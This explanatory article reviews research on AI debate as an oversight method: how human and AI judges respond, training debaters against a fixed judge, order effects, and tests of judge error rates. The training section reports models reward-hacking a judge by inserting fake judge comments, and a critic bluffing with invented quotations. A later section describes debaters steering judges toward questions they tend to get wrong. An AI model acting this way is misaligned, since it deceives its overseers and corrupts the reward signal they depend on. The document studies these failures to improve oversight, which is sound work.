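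The questions had no agreed answers, so the study couldn't measure accuracy. Each model also debated the other three rather than a copy of itself, so the opponents weren't equally strong. The study does suggest that sincere belief gives a debater an advantage, which helps the judge only when the belief is true. If both superhuman debaters shared a mistaken belief, a judge might hear the strongest case for the wrong answer.

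### People change their minds more than AI judges do

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues tested debates on questions that did have correct answers. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and 507 people took part across five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, so the debaters were equally strong, and each spoke three times. Judges chose between two statements before and after the debate.

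The experimenters wanted about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the number of correct judges from 38 to 53 out of 92 (41.3 to 57.6 percent). A single adviser made no significant difference to accuracy (51 to 49 percent). In another experiment, taking a weighted vote of several judges raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent.

This is evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes even when they can see no hidden source and the debaters know far more. But about two in five people were still wrong afterwards, so it doesn't show that people can judge such debates reliably. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on that point rose from 51 to 58 percent, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

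AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In most experiments with AI judges, debate did not improve accuracy nearly as much as it had for people.

But these models started with much more knowledge, so they had less to gain from the debate. Even after the debate apparently misled it, Claude Sonnet 4 was right more often than the human judges. People may be better than models at changing their minds in response to a debate but still judge a given question less accurately.

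Using several AI judges didn't solve the problem. When groups of similar models discussed a debate, models that started in a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than models that started in a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in groups that contained different kinds of models.

### Training against a judge that stays the same

Most of these debaters had never trained to win debates. Training gives a debater many chances to learn what a particular judge gets wrong, so testing trained debaters is a better way to find out whether stronger persuaders will exploit a judge who doesn't improve.

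Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran such a test at Google DeepMind. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob.

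Without an opponent, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. By 30 percent of the way through training, she did this about 90 percent of the time. Her scores from the judge rose while her answers became less accurate.

The judge remained reliable for much longer with Bob in the game. Alice's accuracy reached 74.7 percent, against a peak of 72.6 percent without him and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers instead of a judge. The gain was only about two percentage points, but accuracy then stayed close to its peak. This stability matters because developers working on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

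The experiment also supports the pessimists. When Bob could write as much as he liked, he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues limited him to between 50 and 150 words, and they expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They recognize that the limit also stops Bob from explaining subtle errors. 150 words may be far too few to explain a flaw buried in an enormous body of evidence.

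They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to bluff, often inventing quotations from Alice. The judge accepted many of his criticisms even though it could see her solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate again and brought her own accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge, but she too began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

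The judge's limits may also hold back an honest critic. In a separate experiment, Bob received a reward for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant supporting or attacking Alice's solution. He learned to do this slowly, although he had no trouble learning to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when that was his only task.

Kenton and colleagues describe a research experiment, and do not report that Google has used debate to train a model for release.

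### Letting AI systems take over the judging

Kenton and colleagues suggest that it might be more realistic for each generation of AI models to judge the next than for people to judge superhuman debaters themselves. Debate with human judges would then have to work only until people had an AI system they could trust as a judge.

The training experiment gives this plan some support, since a weaker model provided a useful signal for a stronger one. But that judge was only one step below the debaters and from the same family of models. Kenton and colleagues warn that a human judge facing superhuman AI, or a trusted model facing a much stronger one, might fail in quite different ways.

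Repeating the process also gives errors more chances to enter. If each generation had an independent 95 percent chance of producing a reliable judge for the next, ten generations in a row would succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Developers might catch and correct some failures, but if related models share a blind spot, the same mistake could pass through every generation undetected.

People would also have to decide when an AI judge was ready. Elasky and colleagues propose testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The first test requires questions with known answers. These are easy to find in programming and mathematics, but an AI judge would be most useful on questions whose answers nobody knows. For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether the benefits of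 debate carry over to such cases.

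## How to tell whether enough evidence has been shown

No one can check the verdict without knowing the right answer, but the debate itself may show signs that the judge has seen too little evidence. An easy one to look for is a result that depends on who speaks last.

### Reversing the order

Suppose Alice gives a higher answer than Bob, and the judge ends at 80 percent when Alice speaks last and at 40 percent when Bob does. These beliefs are 40 points apart, so at least one of them is wrong by 20 points or more. In general, if reversing the order moves the judge's final belief by *δ*, the belief is wrong by at least *δ*/2 in at least one of the two orders. Kovařík and Carey derive this for feature debate and suggest as a rule of thumb that if the order makes a significant difference, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth.

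The bound holds whatever causes the gap. The judge may have run out of time before hearing a reply, as with the 21 locked doors, where the judge keeps changing sides and *δ* is about 0.96. Or the judge may tend to side with the latest speaker. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time because their earlier work had found that judges could lean towards whoever spoke second. More evidence would help a judge who ran out of time, but it wouldn't remove a bias towards the latest speaker.

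A gap can also arise by chance. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight independent verdicts on each debate and averaged them. If a judge is undecided in both orders, two averages of eight votes will differ by at least 25 points nearly half the time, so the test needs many more votes.

Irving and colleagues list several ways to remove an advantage from speaking first or second. The debaters can speak simultaneously, or they can debate in both orders and have the judge assess the two debates together. The judge could also give one side extra points, as in Go, where the player who moves second gets 6.5. These changes make the contest fairer without necessarily showing the judge any more evidence, so it makes sense to measure the advantage before removing it.

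### Verdicts that are wrong in both orders

A large gap proves that something is wrong, but a small gap doesn't prove that the judge has seen enough evidence. In the debate about the drug, the weights add up to the same total in any order, so *δ* is zero, yet the judge ends at 0.7 percent instead of 99.3 percent. When the question is whether an odd number of doors are locked, and each door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, the judge stays at 1/2 in both orders, so *δ* is again zero.

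The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits gives some idea of how many failures the test would miss. With six pixels and precommitment, the liar won on 12.6 percent of the images when playing second and 9.6 percent when playing first. Irving and colleagues point out that playing second can't hurt in this game, because a player can ignore the opponent's last move and play as they would have when going first. So the liar could win in either order on roughly 9.6 percent of the images. Reversing the order would have exposed only the other 3 percent, about a quarter of the liar's possible wins.

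### How much weight could still be missing

Kovařík and Carey describe another check, which works when the pieces of evidence are independent and each debater reveals the strongest ones first. Each item a debater has left can then have no more weight than the last one that debater revealed. If the judge also knows how many relevant items exist, the judge can multiply the number unseen by this limit to find the most that the missing evidence could change the log-odds.

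After 11 rounds of the debate about the drug, the judge has seen 21 of the 1,010 records and the log-odds stand at −4.89. Alice's latest record weighed 0.01, so none of the 989 unseen records can add more than that. Bob's latest item was an irrelevant fact, so he has nothing left. The log-odds on all the evidence could therefore be as high as

−4.89 + 989 × 0.01 = +5.00.

The probability that the drug helps could be anything from 0.7 to 99.3 percent, and the judge should not trust the verdict.

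In the other version of this example, each side had only ten relevant records, so both debaters would have to use an irrelevant fact in the eleventh round. The judge could then conclude that neither had any relevant records left and safely stop at +5. The judge has seen about 20 relevant records in both versions, and this check shows that they are enough here but far too few in the earlier version.

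Feature debate does not make debaters show their strongest evidence first, because the evidence adds up to the same total in any order. A rule that no item may outweigh the same debater's previous one would make them do so, because a debater who opened with a weak item could not show any stronger ones later.

The same reasoning lets a judge end a debate early. Suppose the debate about the drug has a limit of 100 rounds, with Alice answering 99 percent and Bob 1 percent. After ten rounds the log-odds are −4.9, and Alice can add at most 0.9 in the 90 rounds left. She can't bring the judge back to 50 percent, the midpoint between the two answers, so the judge can stop and give Bob the win. This saves 90 rounds without changing the outcome, but the outcome is wrong. The stopping rule considers only the evidence that the debaters could still show within the limit, and the correct answer also depends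 on evidence that doesn't fit in 100 rounds.

### How many records there are

A drug trial has a list of patients and a charity's accounts have numbered receipts, but nobody has a list of everything that bears on whether a policy reduced unemployment.

The judge may not need to know exactly how many relevant records remain. If the score is −4.89 and no unseen record is worth more than 0.01, the verdict can be wrong only if more than 489 relevant records remain. Alice could claim that at least 490 do, and Bob could pick any number from 1 to 490 and challenge her to produce that record.

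Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same method can give a rough count of relevant documents. If two independent searches each find 100 relevant documents and ten appear in both, each search found about a tenth of them, so the total is about 1,000. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same documents, as searches by two copies of the same AI system probably would.

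Even a correct count is not enough if the pieces of evidence depend on one another, because the weight of each piece then depends on which others the judge has seen. Bowkis and colleagues raise this problem about combining research results. For example, a minor-looking note about a faulty instrument could undermine 100 earlier measurements, so the weight of a debater's latest item no longer limits the weight of the next.

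### An opinion that stops moving

Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate. By the end, further statements should no longer change that opinion much. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, the debate isn't working.

A steady opinion is much weaker evidence that the debate has worked. In the debate about the drug, the judge's belief rises only from 0.7 to 1.8 percent between rounds 10 and 100, but each of those 90 rounds moves it slightly towards Alice. That consistent direction matters more than the size of the change, because a judge who could see that more records like these were coming should have allowed for them already. When small changes keep going the same way, the judge should ask how much longer they would continue.

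Some judges settle on an answer because they were never open to persuasion. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic, then showed them debates on a specific point within it. Accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent among copies with the false belief and rose from 91 to 93 percent among those with the true one. In both groups, most copies kept to the answer that fitted their belief.

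Software can also make a judge's opinion look steadier than it is. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), pairs of AI judges debated each other for up to three rounds. If the software couldn't read a judge's later reply, it kept that judge's previous verdict. It didn't record the original replies or how often this happened, so nobody could tell whether a judge had held its position or the software had failed to read its answer. Anyone who uses a steady opinion as a sign that the debate has shown enough evidence therefore needs to keep the judge's full replies.

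### Arguing that the question can't be settled

The debaters have some idea of how much evidence is missing even when the judge has none, so Irving and colleagues let a debater argue that the question can't be settled within the limit.

They use a small game to show when that argument should succeed. Alice wants a high final score and Bob wants a low one. The full game may last three moves (Alice, Bob, Alice), but the debate has room for only two. The debate is over whether Bob can keep the final score to 4 or less.

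In one version of the game, Bob can answer any opening by ending the game at 4 or less. Some of his other replies would lead to a third move, but he doesn't need them. So if Alice claims that two moves aren't enough to settle the question, Bob can prove her wrong.

In another version, Alice can open with a move that makes Bob choose between ending the game at 10 and letting it continue to a third move. He lets it continue, and the debate stops after two moves, before the game is finished. With all three moves, the score would be 5, so the true answer is that Bob can't keep it to 4. Alice can't show this in two moves, but she can show that the question is still open.

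Both versions contain lines of play that are too long for the debate. Alice wins the argument for ignorance only when she can force the game into one of them. The same standard would suit the debate about the drug. Alice shouldn't win by saying that more evidence may exist, but she should win if she claims that enough records remain to reverse the verdict and Bob can't refute her.

Without a standard of this kind, the answer "we don't know" might always win. A debater can always say that an open question needs more research, and the opponent can't rule out every document that might exist. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues would have Bob answer by naming an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets. If the judge thinks any advantage can always be offset, no question about which holiday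 is better has an answer.

A standard that is too strict leads to unjustified confidence instead, which is harder to notice. Irving and colleagues consider this the more serious mistake: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

The judge could also decline to give a verdict. Kovařík and Carey mention letting the judge ignore debates that seem suspicious or uninformative. This would help if judges could tell when they were likely to be wrong.

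People seem to have some ability to tell whether they have seen enough evidence. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after reading a debate. Overall, 61.3 percent of their verdicts were right. Of the 27.6 percent of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85, 75.0 percent were right, which implies that about 56 percent of the rest were. The experimenters grouped the verdicts by confidence afterwards, so the result doesn't show how people would behave if they could decline to answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that, on claims about COVID-19, debate moved people's confidence towards the truth more than a single adviser did.

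Even so, a quarter of the most confident verdicts were wrong. A judge may also be confident only because the evidence that would have raised doubts is missing, so a filter that removes uncertain verdicts would keep the wrong verdict about the drug.

### Testing judges on questions with known answers

Developers can test judges in advance on questions whose answers they know. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes doing this with trial debates in fields such as mathematics. If judges were wrong 1 percent of the time, they would have about a 5 percent chance of getting 300 debates right in a row, so a perfect score would be good evidence that their error rate on similar questions is below 1 percent. But the sketch acknowledges that the result may not carry over to questions nobody can check, and it does not specify how low the error rate needs to be.

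The judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections should be counted separately. In the three model pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped, adding a critic reduced how often the judge accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong acceptances worse for training because they teach a model that flawed reasoning earns a reward.

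Developers also need to repeat the test as the debaters improve. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Alice learned to fool the judge during training, so a single test beforehand would have missed this.

Developers could test whether debates show enough evidence by choosing questions for which a person or program can review all the evidence. They could hold debates of 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds on each question and see how many rounds it takes for the verdicts to match those the full evidence supports. The result would apply to a new question only if weight were spread similarly across its evidence, because two sets of 1,010 records can need very different numbers of rounds.

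Debaters can also lead a judge away from the kinds of questions that the test covered. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers judges who are wrong on at most a small fraction *ε* of questions, when nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting Bob overturn any of the judge's answers, up to a fraction *ε* of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can then win only if her argument would survive that many mistakes, wherever they fell.

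The protection a low error rate gives depends on which questions are used to measure it. Suppose a test finds that judges are wrong on 1 in 100 ordinary questions. Trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that rarely come up otherwise. If all of these fell within the 1 percent, the judge would be wrong throughout the debate despite doing well on the test.

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how an experiment could establish *ε* when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could answer some of them more accurately, which would help if developers knew what the debaters were likely to ask. Another option, he said, was to raise *ε* until debate stopped making progress on useful tasks and then lower it a little. He called this option not amazing and acknowledged that it would set *ε* by what keeps the method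 competitive rather than by what is safe.
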